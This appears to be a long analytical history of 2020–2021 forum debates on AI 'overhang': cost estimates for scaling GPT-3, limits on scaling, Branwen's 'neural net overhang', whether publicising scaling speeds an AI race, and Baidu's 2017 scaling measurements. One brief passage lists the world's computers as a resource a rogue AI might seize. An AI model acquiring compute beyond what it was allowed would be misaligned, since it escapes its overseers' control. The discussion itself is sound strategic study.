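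Jones feared there was already an overhang, in which AI would prove much more capable than anyone expected once somebody realised it could be built. He thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

### What the money could buy

Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff, judging by the author list and the size of OpenAI. He compared this with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, a total of $120 billion that he rounded to $100 billion. A model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would cost $500 million at the same price per unit of compute, or half a per cent of the rounded total. Jones allowed for $1 billion or more, and noted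 that the self-driving car company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

He also worked out the price of a petaflop/s-day. His estimate used Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost about $10,000 and did 30 trillion operations a second, so a lab needed about 33 of them to reach one petaflop/s. If the lab writes off the purchase over a year, each petaflop/s-day costs

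$$\frac{33 \times \$10{,}000}{365} \approx \$900$$

which Jones rounded to $1,000. The cheapest chip he considered was the RTX 2080 Ti, a $1,000 graphics card that could do about 125 trillion operations a second using its specialised circuits for neural networks. Eight of these make a petaflop/s:

$$\frac{8 \times \$1{,}000}{365} \approx \$22$$

Jones gave this as $25. Applied to GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, his two prices give a wide range of costs:

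| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones did not think a lab could reach $25 per petaflop/s-day, because if it could, somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. He treated the price as a lower bound, since it covers only the chips, without electricity or cabling, and assumes that they run at full speed all year. His argument didn't depend on that price, because a hundredfold model was affordable at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day too. He was less careful about the thousandfold model, which he priced at $1 billion for a million petaflop/s-days, although a thousand times GPT-3's compute is 3.6 million.

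One commenter objected that the cost of a single run understates the total cost, because researchers train a model many times with different settings. Another replied that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, and that the scaling laws made a single run less risky.

### What might stop a lab

Jones listed seven possible limits. The most awkward came from OpenAI's paper, in which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. That much compute would cost about $10 million at Jones's higher price, and a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3 would use 36 times as much. When a commenter asked whether GPT-3 was therefore almost at the limit, Jones admitted that he might be misunderstanding something. He guessed that the breakdown reflected the 1,024-token passages in OpenAI's experiments, and that longer passages would give a model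 more to learn. Another commenter found a measurement in the paper's appendix showing that passage length did affect the loss, although the formulas treated the effect as negligible.

Branwen thought the paper located the breakdown only vaguely, between 10^4 and 10^6 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 was still on the curve, and he suspected that its longer passages of 2,048 tokens had pushed the breakdown further away. He concluded that it might lie beyond the models under discussion. This is possible for a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute, but one with a thousand times would need 3.6 million petaflop/s-days, which is above his range. He expected the loss to keep falling after the breakdown, but more slowly and with a greater need for data. The breakdown also depended on OpenAI's advice on dividing compute between model size and training data, which Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected.

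Passage length was a separate limit. In a standard transformer, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the length, so a passage fifty times longer takes 2,500 times as much. Jones saw many plausible ways around this, but thought they might take longer than months. A commenter pointed to designs that relate each token to only some of the others.

Jones was less worried about running out of text. He reckoned that a model's training text should grow with the square root of its compute. The exponents in OpenAI's paper give almost the same answer, because the data formula keeps pace with the compute formula only if

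$$D \propto C^{0.050/0.095} \approx C^{0.53}$$

A model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would then need about 32 times GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion. Jones pointed out that the world's 130 million books contain more words than that, and that books are a small part of what people write. But a lab can train only on the text it can obtain in digital form. The requirement is also higher under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe. Their Chinchilla model used 1.4 trillion tokens with about twice GPT-3's compute, so the thousandfold model would need around 30 trillion.

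Jones estimated that GPT-3 took the equivalent of 500 V100s running for a year, so a model trained with a thousand times the compute would need 500,000 for a year, and they would have to exchange data constantly. He did not know enough about distributed training to judge how serious a problem this was. He thought engineers could design around it, though testing their designs might take more than a few months. A commenter suggested training a smaller network a hundred times and combining the answers, which would improve results less than training one large network but would still use the available compute.

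The other problem was the supply of GPUs. GPT-3's $5 million of V100s came to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data centre sales, so a project 100 times larger would use up a whole quarter's sales. If several companies started such projects at once, they would have to wait for Nvidia to make more.

The last two limits concerned profit. If many companies trained huge language models, competition could drive the profit on each towards zero, because trained models, unlike drugs, are not protected by patents. Jones doubted that this would matter while so much human work remained to automate. According to the LessWrong page *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, he later told Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that his expectations about spending were "strangely bimodal". He thought a company might plausibly spend $1 billion on a single training run if it could keep competitors out. Cotra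 expected something between monopoly and perfect competition, most likely a handful of large firms.

Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 used 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages. Jones assumed that the hardware cost about five times as much as the electricity, and estimated that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar and that a model a thousand times more expensive to run would cost $2 a page. This is too pessimistic, because running costs depend on a model's parameters and not on how much text it was trained on. A model with a thousand times the training compute would therefore cost far less than a thousand times as much to run.

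By Jones's own account, the obstacles of passage length, networking and chip supply might each take longer than a few months to overcome. His figures support his timetable less well than his claim that the companies could afford much larger models.

Some commenters thought he had underestimated what the money could buy. Branwen cited a recent test of XLNet, a transformer older than GPT-3 but with a more efficient design. With 0.4 billion parameters, it did about as well on a few-shot task as a 5-billion-parameter GPT-3. The commenter Veedrac argued that chips would keep improving. Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips, could fit more than ten times as many circuits into the same area with manufacturing processes already planned. Veedrac added that most promising technologies fail, so it would be a mistake to count on any particular one.

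### Would a larger model be worth buying?

The companies also had to expect a return on larger models. One commenter could not think what Google would do with GPT-3, since it might add little to Gmail's existing text suggestions. Branwen proposed using it to turn web pages and advertisements into numerical summaries for Google's search and advertising systems, where he thought a small improvement would be worth billions. Another commenter noted that Google already used BERT in search.

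One commenter raised a more general objection, that Google might be right to hold back. Enormous compute would have improved the algorithms of 1997 too, but perhaps without producing anything that people would pay for. The commenter asked whether there was at least a 30 per cent chance that Google was not making a mistake. Jones agreed that there was, but answered that a company would be "pants-on-head loony" not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70 per cent. A 70 per cent chance at a trillion-dollar technology is indeed worth far more than a billion dollars, but this assumes that the first company to succeed would keep most of the value, which thin profits would prevent.

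Jones thought that if a thousandfold larger model was plainly better than people at a wide range of work, investment would keep rising until the largest models took a substantial share of the world's output. That could pay for another thousandfold increase, at about $1 trillion. He compared this spending with the Apollo programme, which took a similar share of the economy of its time. If the model could also design better algorithms and chips, growth might accelerate enough for the world economy to double in four years. If it was not an obvious rival to people, progress would probably slow to the pace of hardware improvements. Jones called this last part of his post "theorycrafting".

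### Expensive to train, cheap to run

Branwen also described a second kind of overhang, based on the cost of running a model. He wrote that GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train but only pennies to use. At Jones's rate, the $5 million spent on training would pay for 2.5 billion pages of output. The forum member orthonormal calculated that GPT-3 could write about 700 pages an hour on the power a car's air conditioner draws.

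Branwen called this the "neural net overhang". A lab with enough hardware to train an AGI necessarily has enough to run a great many copies of it as soon as training ends. One commenter found this reassuring, because a system that is so expensive to train can't quickly retrain itself into something stronger. Branwen disagreed, and listed several ways to get more out of a finished network without repeating the full cost:

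- The lab can run thousands of copies at once on the training hardware. For a program like AlphaGo, he estimated that using the hardware to search through more possible moves would add several hundred points to its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength.
- The network can learn related tasks with a small fraction of the training that a new one would need.
- The lab can train a smaller network to imitate the large one, sometimes at a hundredth of the size or running cost.
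- Other systems can use what the network has learned.
- The next network costs less to train because the lab has learned from the first. He recalled a saving of about five times when OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 program from scratch.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, added that if methods exist that need much less compute, the AI might find them quickly.

Branwen's list shows that a lab could multiply a system's output almost overnight, but it is weaker evidence that the system would become much more intelligent. A Go program gains from searching more moves because the rules define exactly which positions are wins, and many real problems have no such test. A thousand copies of a model that can't solve a problem may all fail in the same way.

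### What an overhang means for speaking openly

If Jones was right, companies had everything they needed to build far larger models except the belief that such models would be profitable, so one persuasive post could lead them to spend the money. His own post gave executives an estimate of the cost and a reason to pay it. Before promoting the post, LessWrong's moderators weighed the risk that it would have this effect.

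The post began, however, with a remark by orthonormal in another thread that pointed the other way. GPT-3, orthonormal wrote, "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. Compute gets cheaper every year, whether or not anyone trains a large model.
2. The longer labs wait, the larger the model that they can afford when they finally try.
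3. A late start therefore brings a bigger jump in ability, and gives researchers fewer intermediate systems to study beforehand.
4. If labs start early, the high price of chips keeps each step smaller.

By this argument, openly stating that scaling works could make AI development safer, because it would use up the overhang while it was still small.

This argument accounts for only part of the effect of speaking openly. Early scaling also brings powerful AI closer, which leaves less time for safety research, and its success may attract more money into chips and algorithms, so that available compute grows faster. GPT-3 also used up very little of the overhang Jones described, since its $5 million cost was 0.005 per cent of the three companies' yearly spending. Starting early would not remove the neural net overhang either, because whenever a lab trains a powerful network, it will have the hardware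 to run many copies of it. The case for scaling early is most convincing to someone who thinks alignment research needs advanced models more than it needs time.

Jones's argument soon reached a general technical audience outside the forum when Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) reprinted the start of the post on 28 July. Many commenters were unimpressed. One described GPT-3 as a glorified auto-correct, and others compared the excitement to earlier AI bubbles. A few took the commercial case seriously, including one who likened GPT-3 to the arrival of the web browser Netscape Navigator. These readers didn't control the budgets of Google or Facebook, but their response suggests that a clear argument for scaling would not automatically convince technical people.

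### The forecast fails

Nine months later, a commenter pointed out that nobody had announced a project with close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Google had published a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but it was sparse, so the parameter counts were not comparable. Jones replied that his post now seemed "pretty 'shrill'" and that he regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, the longest period he thought "months" could mean, but he thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely.

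Jones explained that he had wrongly assumed his own extreme reaction to GPT-3 was typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people he would have expected to do the same. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but convincing the people with the money was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this. By then he had changed careers, and he later answered questions on LessWrong about jobs at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

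His explanation matters to the debate over silence because the argument that a public statement could start a race depends on readers responding roughly as the author did. Jones had assumed that executives would, and the evidence from the first nine months suggested that they didn't. Speaking may still have had an effect, since some companies may have begun planning larger models without announcing them, and a slow change of opinion would not have shown up in published models by April 2021.

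In 2021 Branwen said more exactly that GPT-3 had used up the hardware overhang of small-scale industrial research budgets, meaning the compute that a company's research group could buy without exceptional funding. Going much further would require far larger budgets, though still small ones by the standards of other industries. He suggested 10 per cent of the cost of a failed drug, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of running a failed European fusion reactor or particle collider. He thought competitors had imitated GPT-3 without greatly exceeding it because nobody who could approve such spending truly believed in scaling.

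This account explains why Jones's comparison with $100 billion was misleading. A company's total spending shows what it could afford if its leaders agreed, but a research manager has a much smaller budget. A commenter had made the same point in July 2020, doubting that many people at Google could approve even $15 million for a model like GPT-3.

Branwen listed other overhangs that GPT-3 had not used up, including the falling price of chips, the savings from compressing a trained model, and the computers around the world that a rogue AI might be able to use. He thought research budgets were then the main constraint, but expected these overhangs to matter later and many of them to keep growing.

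People still use the overhang argument against pausing AI development, saying that compute would accumulate during a pause and progress would jump when it ended. Critics on LessWrong replied in 2024 that the burden of proof lies with those who make this argument, because people can easily use it to justify speeding up in the name of safety. By late 2025 forum writers were also using "overhang" for abilities, such as writing code, that existing models had but users had not yet learned to draw out.

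## 2020–2021: The argument over whether to say so in public

The most direct argument about speaking openly was in the comments under Jones's overhang post. It began when a reader doubted that Google could have overlooked what OpenAI had seen. Google had invented the transformer, and GPT-2 had already caused a commotion, so the reader asked what had stopped Google or DeepMind from training such models privately. A company close to AGI would have good commercial and safety reasons not to announce it.

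### A persuasive comment

Branwen answered that the companies had no such model because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as people at OpenAI did. He gave the same account of each lab's attitude as in his essay. He added that competitors could copy OpenAI's work fairly easily, although they should not underestimate the amount of tweaking, and that the compute would cost little by the standards of AlphaGo or Waymo. He wrote that they lacked "the courage of their convictions", which no amount of money could buy.

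Branwen expected rival labs to be too set in their ways to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. He pointed out that critics had attacked each of OpenAI's demonstrations of scaling, from GPT-1 to GPT-3. He thought most people would sooner write a tweet calling GPT-3 a dead end than abandon their own work and budget tens of millions of dollars for compute.

One reader thanked him and promised to share the comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit. Another objected that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI research group and that the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them".

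The objection was reasonable, because an executive who believed Branwen would have learned that a rival was onto something important, that catching up was cheap, and that only timidity prevented it. Branwen said he was explaining why this would not happen, but in doing so he also told the companies what they were doing wrong.

The objector's view of OpenAI is harder to assess. In its charter, as quoted in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, the company promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. That commitment concerned the last stage of development and did not cover what OpenAI would do if several rivals copied GPT-3 in 2020.

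Others on the same forums already thought OpenAI had made things worse. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an earlier post, argued that people worried about AI had given money to trusted parties to solve the problem, and that those parties had used it to make the problem worse. Anyone who agreed would not object to rivals on the grounds that OpenAI was good, but might still object to a larger race.

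### What the replies disputed

Jones replied that it was "not a hard thought" for a technology executive to wonder why a competitor had a transformative capability that his own company lacked. He said he would be very surprised if senior people at Google Brain and DeepMind were not already fighting over their long-term view of AI. He also thought the comment mattered far less than the API, which had given everybody compelling evidence.

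Jones thought the bigger question was why OpenAI had released the API at that point, since doing so gave its rivals concrete warning of what it might deploy in another six or twelve months. He suggested that OpenAI had not expected developers to take to GPT-3 so strongly, or had just thought the release would be cool. He also wondered whether the API was a demonstration for investors, who might supply the $10 billion OpenAI would need to keep up with Google. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to advertise the results of scaling, regardless of what people on LessWrong decided to keep quiet about.

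Another commenter doubted that Jones's first point proved much. Any carmaker could have concluded at any time in the previous fifteen years that electric cars were the future, but the traditional ones had been very slow to switch. Large organisations are hard to change, so an executive might have the right idea and still change nothing. Someone else agreed, adding that carmakers had always thought electric cars were far enough off to justify only a small research programme. They had never had a "fire alarm", Yudkowsky's term for a signal that makes it acceptable to act.

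The car comparison weakens both Jones's argument and the objector's. If companies can ignore an obvious idea for fifteen years, it isn't safe to assume that Google was already acting on scaling. But a company that resists an obvious idea for that long is also unlikely to change course because of a forum comment. Still, Jones describes executives fighting over strategy, and in a nearly even fight, a well-written essay can help one side even if it contains nothing new to either.

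The debate was partly too late. According to another reply, Michael Nielsen had already shared the comment on Twitter, where it had 126 likes and 29 retweets.

### The moderators' decision

LessWrong's moderators "curate" some posts by promoting them and sending them to more readers. The moderator who curated Jones's post praised its rough estimates and Branwen's comment, which he found a useful starting point for understanding the field, though not a complete account. He had worried that promoting the idea of an overhang might encourage AI companies to scale up drastically without concern for safety, but after talking to more people, he decided that the post did not add much risk.

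Jones asked what had convinced him. The moderator's answer combined several considerations:

- Many people in machine learning already held the view in the post, so slightly reducing their number would make little difference. A good summary could create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the argument and knows that others know it, which makes it easier to coordinate.
- Jones stressed the safety concerns more than most people who wrote about such things. If his post didn't circulate, he expected the next one on the subject to stress them much less.
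- Curation mainly reached people who cared about safety. The post had already found readers on Hacker News and elsewhere, so if it was harmful, the harm was mostly done, and holding it back would hinder the people most concerned about safety.

The last consideration is the most convincing, but it justifies only the decision to curate. It would not have helped Jones decide whether to publish, and if every moderator relied on it, any harmful post that spread quickly would qualify for promotion.

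The claim about common knowledge raises a different difficulty. Branwen had just described scaling as the theory of an "extreme fringe", which seems to conflict with the moderator's impression that the view was reasonably frequent. Both could be right if many individual researchers believed in scaling but the people who set budgets did not. In that case, common knowledge might help safety researchers coordinate, but it might also help believers inside a company win the argument for a larger model. The moderator didn't explain why the effect on safety researchers would be larger.

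The post met some scepticism from a wider audience. Among the 85 comments on Slashdot's *Are we in an AI overhang?*, one advised others to ignore anything from LessWrong because, the commenter said, a cult leader ran it. An account named gwern complained that nobody had mentioned Elon Musk's remarks about GPT-3 in the *New York Times*, and took this as a sign that the informed commenters had long since left Slashdot. Readers who distrust a source are hard to persuade, however good its argument, and executives at Google had no particular reason to trust LessWrong.

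### How much could one post matter?

The people in the thread gave reasons but no numbers. Their disagreement becomes clearer if the risk from a post is split into three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a lab able to scale had not yet had the thought, at least not seriously enough to act on it.
- *q* is the chance that the post changes the lab's budget, if the lab had not.
- *m* is the number of months by which the lab then starts earlier than it otherwise would have.

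The expected speed-up from one post reaching one lab is

$$\text{expected months gained} = p \times q \times m$$

The following figures are invented, purely to illustrate how the positions differ. No one in the thread proposed them.

| Position | *p* | *q* | *m* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader who objected to sharing | 50% | 5% | 12 months | about 9 days |
| Jones: executives have the thought, and the API is better evidence | 10% | 0.5% | 6 months | about 2 hours |
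| The electric-car comparison: big companies rarely turn | 90% | 0.1% | 36 months | about 1 day |

The objection holds only if *p*, *q* and *m* are all fairly large. Jones disputed *p* by saying that the thought was easy to have, and *q* by saying that the API had already supplied stronger evidence. The electric-car commenter disagreed about *p*, since having an idea is not the same as acting on it. The electric-car comparison implies a very small *q* but a large *m*, because a company that would otherwise have waited for years could gain years. The moderator's remark that somebody else would soon write a similar post is an argument that *m* is small.

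These positions differ by a factor of about a hundred, although none of the individual numbers looks absurd, which is probably why the two sides found each other's conclusions so strange. Whether "the labs already know" is only one of the three factors being multiplied, so people who discuss only that question leave out the other two.

Jones's failed forecast suggests that *q* was small, at least in the short run. As for *m*, Branwen judged in 2022 that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved a long way towards scaling since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly. If GPT-3's results were enough to persuade them within months, a comment written in July 2020 could not have sped them up by much. But posts may still have helped to persuade individual researchers, who then persuaded their managers.

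Even nine days could matter to someone who thinks human survival is at stake. If, again for illustration, 100 people were working full-time on alignment in 2020, bringing powerful AI nine days closer would take 900 calendar days from them in total, or about two and a half years of one person's time. A post would make up for that loss if it persuaded one capable person to start work on alignment two and a half years sooner. With the numbers assigned to Jones, a post would have to gain only about nine days of one person's work.

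Jones himself is a documented example of such a person, though by his own account an unusual one.

The calculation leaves out the race between labs, which the objector mainly feared. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with settings that give two equally ignorant teams a one-in-two chance of disaster, adding a third team raises the chance to two in three. If a post has a 2.5 per cent chance of bringing in a third lab that would never have joined otherwise, as the objector's *p* and *q* imply, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of disaster, which is a lot for one post. With Jones's *p* and *q*, it adds less than 0.01 points. The added risk is smaller still if the lab would have joined anyway, as almost everyone in the thread seemed to expect.

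The best case for silence requires only a small chance that a post would influence a lab, a large loss if it did, and some other way of telling the people who work on safety. The case for speaking rests mostly on OpenAI's papers and API, which had already made the hypothesis available to any lab that was paying attention. Silence on a forum would therefore mainly keep the news from people who didn't read machine-learning papers, including many who cared about safety.

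### Compared with what?

In August 2020 the argument moved from a comment about OpenAI to OpenAI itself, when users in a LessWrong thread discussed whether the company's work would unintentionally increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Critics in the thread took up the 2019 dispute over appeals to consequences.

Vaniver, a long-standing forum member, gave a fairly favourable answer. He believed OpenAI devoted a larger fraction of its technical staff than DeepMind did to reasoning about and reducing risks. The fraction was smaller than MIRI's, but he considered MIRI a very high bar, and he had no good sense of whether OpenAI's was high enough.

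He thought OpenAI affected the world mainly by influencing the people it hired and not influencing those it didn't. He divided this influence into resources, direction-shifting and osmosis. To explain resources, he imagined two researchers, Dr Light, whose interests point in a good direction, and Dr Wily, whose interests point in a bad one. Giving money and computers to one has the opposite effect from giving them to the other. Direction-shifting is a lab's power to change what its researchers work on, and osmosis is what they absorb from their colleagues.

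Under this approach, the company's overall effect depends on what its staff would otherwise have been doing. If OpenAI's engineers would have been building large models at a lab with fewer people working on safety, hiring them could reduce risk even while they made GPT-3. If they would have been doing something unrelated to AI, hiring them looks much worse.

"Increases risk" therefore has no clear meaning without a baseline, and people in these discussions used several. A commenter on the EA Forum compared OpenAI with the rest of the industry. Vicarious and Numenta were explicitly trying to build AGI without doing any safety research, and the commenter was unsure whether Google Brain had a safety team. He warned against criticising OpenAI more than companies that took safety less seriously.

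Others considered what would have happened if nobody had founded OpenAI. In 2021, one LessWrong commenter doubted that AI labs would have cooperated much in the previous six years even without it. Another wrote that GPT-3 had non-trivially raised the odds of doomsday, and someone replied that DeepMind had far more resources. If DeepMind had released GPT-3 first, and if scaling up a language model was enough for AGI, there would have been less time between learning what AGI would look like and having it. This is a version of the overhang argument, and it makes OpenAI's early, relatively cheap demonstration look like a warning.

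A third comparison is with what OpenAI could have done instead, such as keeping its scaling curves private. This is the fairest test of a particular decision to publish, and the closest to the question of whether to state the scaling hypothesis. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe how long rivals would have taken to produce the same curves. Someone could consider OpenAI a better leader than any rival and still regret that it published its January 2020 paper.

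The baseline continued to matter after 2021. One signatory of an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments still considered OpenAI a net-positive influence on existential risk (*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, 2023). Someone can want the whole industry to slow down without believing that its most prominent company made things worse.

### October 2021: is this a subject for a forum?

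By October 2021 the argument had largely shifted from whether to reveal that scaling worked to whether to publicly criticise OpenAI, the company that had demonstrated it. Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that its founders' other achievements were negligible by comparison. He blamed the launch for spoiling a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI.

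The LessWrong post *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* took up the remark. Its author was unsure about OpenAI's effect, and about whether people should publicly debate if a person or organisation had accidentally increased existential risk. He thought spontaneously raising the question on Twitter was unlikely to be the best way, and asked people to discuss first whether to have the conversation at all. A commenter wondered what reasons for reticence about OpenAI would not also apply to Microsoft or the European Union. The author replied that he could imagine a greater chance of insulting individuals who mattered, but that he didn't really know.

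Lincoln Quirk opposed public discussion. He thought a forum debate would have no effect on what was happening but could create the conditions for a culture war. Others disagreed that it would have no effect, since many people who cared about alignment read LessWrong and might change their relationship with OpenAI as a result. At one point readers had voted Quirk's comment down to −2, and someone who disagreed with him protested that a forum cannot have a good conversation if its members bury an honest opinion.

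The answer that drew the most support from an OpenAI employee in the thread came from Anna Salamon, a founder of CFAR. She had once behaved as if a "benevolent conspiracy" were working out which conversations could usefully influence the politics of AI, and had assumed that its benefits outweighed those of keeping LessWrong's readers informed. She now believed in it less. She had also come to think that people needed to reason in public because they had no working private forum that spanned several organisations and kept a record, as a LessWrong thread does. She shared Quirk's concern about a culture war, but proposed trying unusually hard to avoid treating arguments as soldiers.

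Salamon's change of mind bears on the case for silence about scaling. Asking people to stay quiet makes sense if somebody better informed is deciding what they should stay quiet about and telling the right people in private. If nobody is doing that, the information doesn't reach those who could use it. Salamon had stopped acting as if such a group existed. That doesn't prove there was none, but she had helped to run one of the organisations that would probably have known.

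She invited anyone who thought she was missing something to say so publicly. A reply called public discussion ineffective, because people on the forum did not understand OpenAI's plans and incentives, and would therefore suggest useless things. The same reply then gave several ways in which it could do harm:

- Many OpenAI employees had come from this community, and would find it painful to see friends plotting against them, especially if they thought those friends were misinformed. They might respond by cutting off contact.
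- OpenAI had dealt with bad publicity before, and its managers could tell staff to ignore the critics.
- The employees most sympathetic to the criticism might leave, so that those who remained would be less willing to listen.
- Hearing a bad argument makes people more resistant to a better one later.

These are good reasons to be careful about accusing a company, but they apply much less to making a technical claim, because nobody at OpenAI would have felt betrayed by an essay arguing that the company was right about scaling. The reply therefore helps explain why the discussion was more uncomfortable in 2021 than in July 2020, when the worry had been about encouraging OpenAI's competitors.

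The reply proposed private one-to-one meetings instead. The writer said that people at their own company handled sensitive decisions by exchanging direct messages until one person was clearly responsible for the problem, and that person then held the necessary conversations. The writer was unsure whether this could work between LessWrong and OpenAI. It works in a company because everyone answers to the same management, and nobody had the authority to take responsibility for a problem that involved a forum and several charities and competing labs. A member of the LessWrong team said they had considered building the kind of private forum Salamon described, but had never found the time.

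The OpenAI employee, who had worked there for over five years, firmly supported having these conversations publicly. The conversations had made the employee "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times", and newer colleagues were suffering in the same way. The employee thought LessWrong handled bad-faith arguments better than most communities, and that in some others such a conversation could do more harm than good. To the employee, it seemed valuable to discuss which projects might increase existential risk, but not what technology executives thought of one another.

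One employee welcoming criticism is useful evidence against the prediction that staff would close ranks, but people who felt hurt had less reason to post. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 described another bias on the EA Forum. He wrote that former insiders with a bad impression of the company felt constrained in what they could say, and had a conflict of interest if they now worked for a competitor, as he did. The public discussion therefore lacked some of the best-informed critics.

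### Was publication the mistake?

Some commenters in the October thread blamed OpenAI for making scaling public. One wrote that there were now two leading labs to coordinate instead of one, and that OpenAI had encouraged the idea that researchers should share AI with everyone, which would make it harder for a lab to be secretive when secrecy mattered most. "Scaling laws and GPT tech are public knowledge now", the commenter wrote, and this was motivating other organisations to build similar systems and attracting investment. The commenter conceded that all this would presumably have happened eventually, but thought OpenAI had sped it up.

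Another participant had long thought the race was already out of control, with competitors nobody could even list, and asked whether GPT-3 was really a different kind of escalation from AlphaGo in 2016. The first commenter granted that a race might have been inevitable and that DeepMind was not much better. The disagreement therefore again depended on *m*, the time publication had saved competitors, which neither side estimated.

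One reply defended openness by comparing it with arms control. The treaties that reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals relied on verification, because each country needed to know what the other was doing before it would disarm. By the same reasoning, a lab that cannot see its rivals' work will rush, but a lab that knows its rivals always publish, and that it will be a few months behind at worst, can stop and think about alignment.

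The critic of publication agreed that leading labs should share information when AGI is very close, but argued that publishing to the whole world brings in more contenders and shortens the time available. The defender answered that trust takes years to build, and that people who would not trust one another with GPT-3 would certainly not trust one another with AGI. The critic replied that withholding GPT-3's weights from the public showed only that OpenAI distrusted at least one person in the world, not that it distrusted DeepMind or Anthropic.

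The critic has the stronger argument about models. Arms inspectors report to the parties to a treaty and do not publish bomb designs, so the comparison supports private disclosure between labs at least as well as it supports publication. The comparison works better for forecasts. A lab that announces how much compute it plans to use and what results it expects gives its rivals some of the reassurance of an inspection without handing over the model.

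The same month, a writer on the EA Forum asked why effective altruists were not "freaking out" about OpenAI. He suggested withdrawing funding and no longer advertising the company's jobs. More drastically, he suggested organising Microsoft employees to stop supplying OpenAI with computing power, and persuading other labs not to hire anyone who stayed at OpenAI in a non-safety role. He said he was asking why others weren't advocating such measures, not advocating them himself, but his post was close to the culture war that Quirk had predicted.

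The post also quoted Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, on what may be the most uncomfortable argument for silence from these years. Berger described Michael Nielsen's view that worries about AI risk had helped cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so had sped up AI in general. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad, but said he had not seen the effective altruism community grapple with it much.

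If Nielsen was right, both the warnings and the technical claim were dangerous, because people who believe that AI will be powerful and dangerous may decide to build it themselves. Telling only the safety community about scaling would not remove that risk. Jones is again the awkward example, since his change of career took him to Anthropic, which trains large language models. People who think Anthropic makes the race safer can count his move as a benefit of Branwen's openness, while those who disagree can count it as a harm.

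Others thought people were still saying too little. Ten months after Jones called his own post shrill, the forum member Tomás B. returned to the comments. He said he had heard from engineers who trained large models that many of those best placed to know expected AGI within about five to ten years. He asked people with very short timelines to post more about them, "assuming common knowledge of short timelines is a good thing", because LessWrong discussed the position far less than he expected, given how many people seemed to hold it.

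## 2020–2021: What Google, DeepMind and other labs were training

Everyone in the July 2020 argument had to guess what OpenAI's rivals were doing. Branwen's comment was the most detailed guess, and readers can now check much of it, because several labs have since published the sizes of the models they trained at the time, when they trained them and how much compute they used.

### Branwen's diagnosis, claim by claim

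Branwen made six claims that the published record can test:

1. Neither lab had a model like GPT-3.
2. Google Brain was too practical and short-term to spend heavily on a speculative idea. It would try something like GShard, a very large translation model, mostly because it expected to be able to use it in Google Translate.
3. DeepMind, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis in particular, expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the brain module by module. Branwen thought this would take another decade or two. He cited Agent57, a program for Atari games that combined many separate techniques. DeepMind would spend freely on one method only after someone had found a version that scaled, as with its game-playing program AlphaZero.
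4. OpenAI was making a start-up's bet on scale, because it had neither DeepMind's funding nor its staff and could not win by DeepMind's methods.
5. Rivals could copy OpenAI fairly easily and for a modest sum, but lacked "the courage of their convictions".
6. They would not try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late.

He also described the scaling hypothesis as an important truth that was still a secret. Whether it was still a secret was the easiest part to check, even in 2020.

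### Baidu's measurements of 2017

Fourteen months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how errors fall as training data grow (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They trained leading neural networks in four fields on samples of the same data, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each sample they searched for the network size that did best, and they tested every network on the same held-out examples. The experiments took the equivalent of about 50 years on a single graphics chip.

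In every field the error followed a power law. The exponent sets how much the error falls when the training data double:

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4.4% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6.3% |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 8.5% |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 19% |
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 19% |

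The researchers measured error differently in different fields, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Theory had predicted an exponent of at least 0.5, and the researchers could not explain why the measured exponents were smaller.

They also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had nearly identical exponents. They concluded that in many practical settings a lab could expect predictable gains just by enlarging its data and models. They called this a lower-risk complement to searching for new designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

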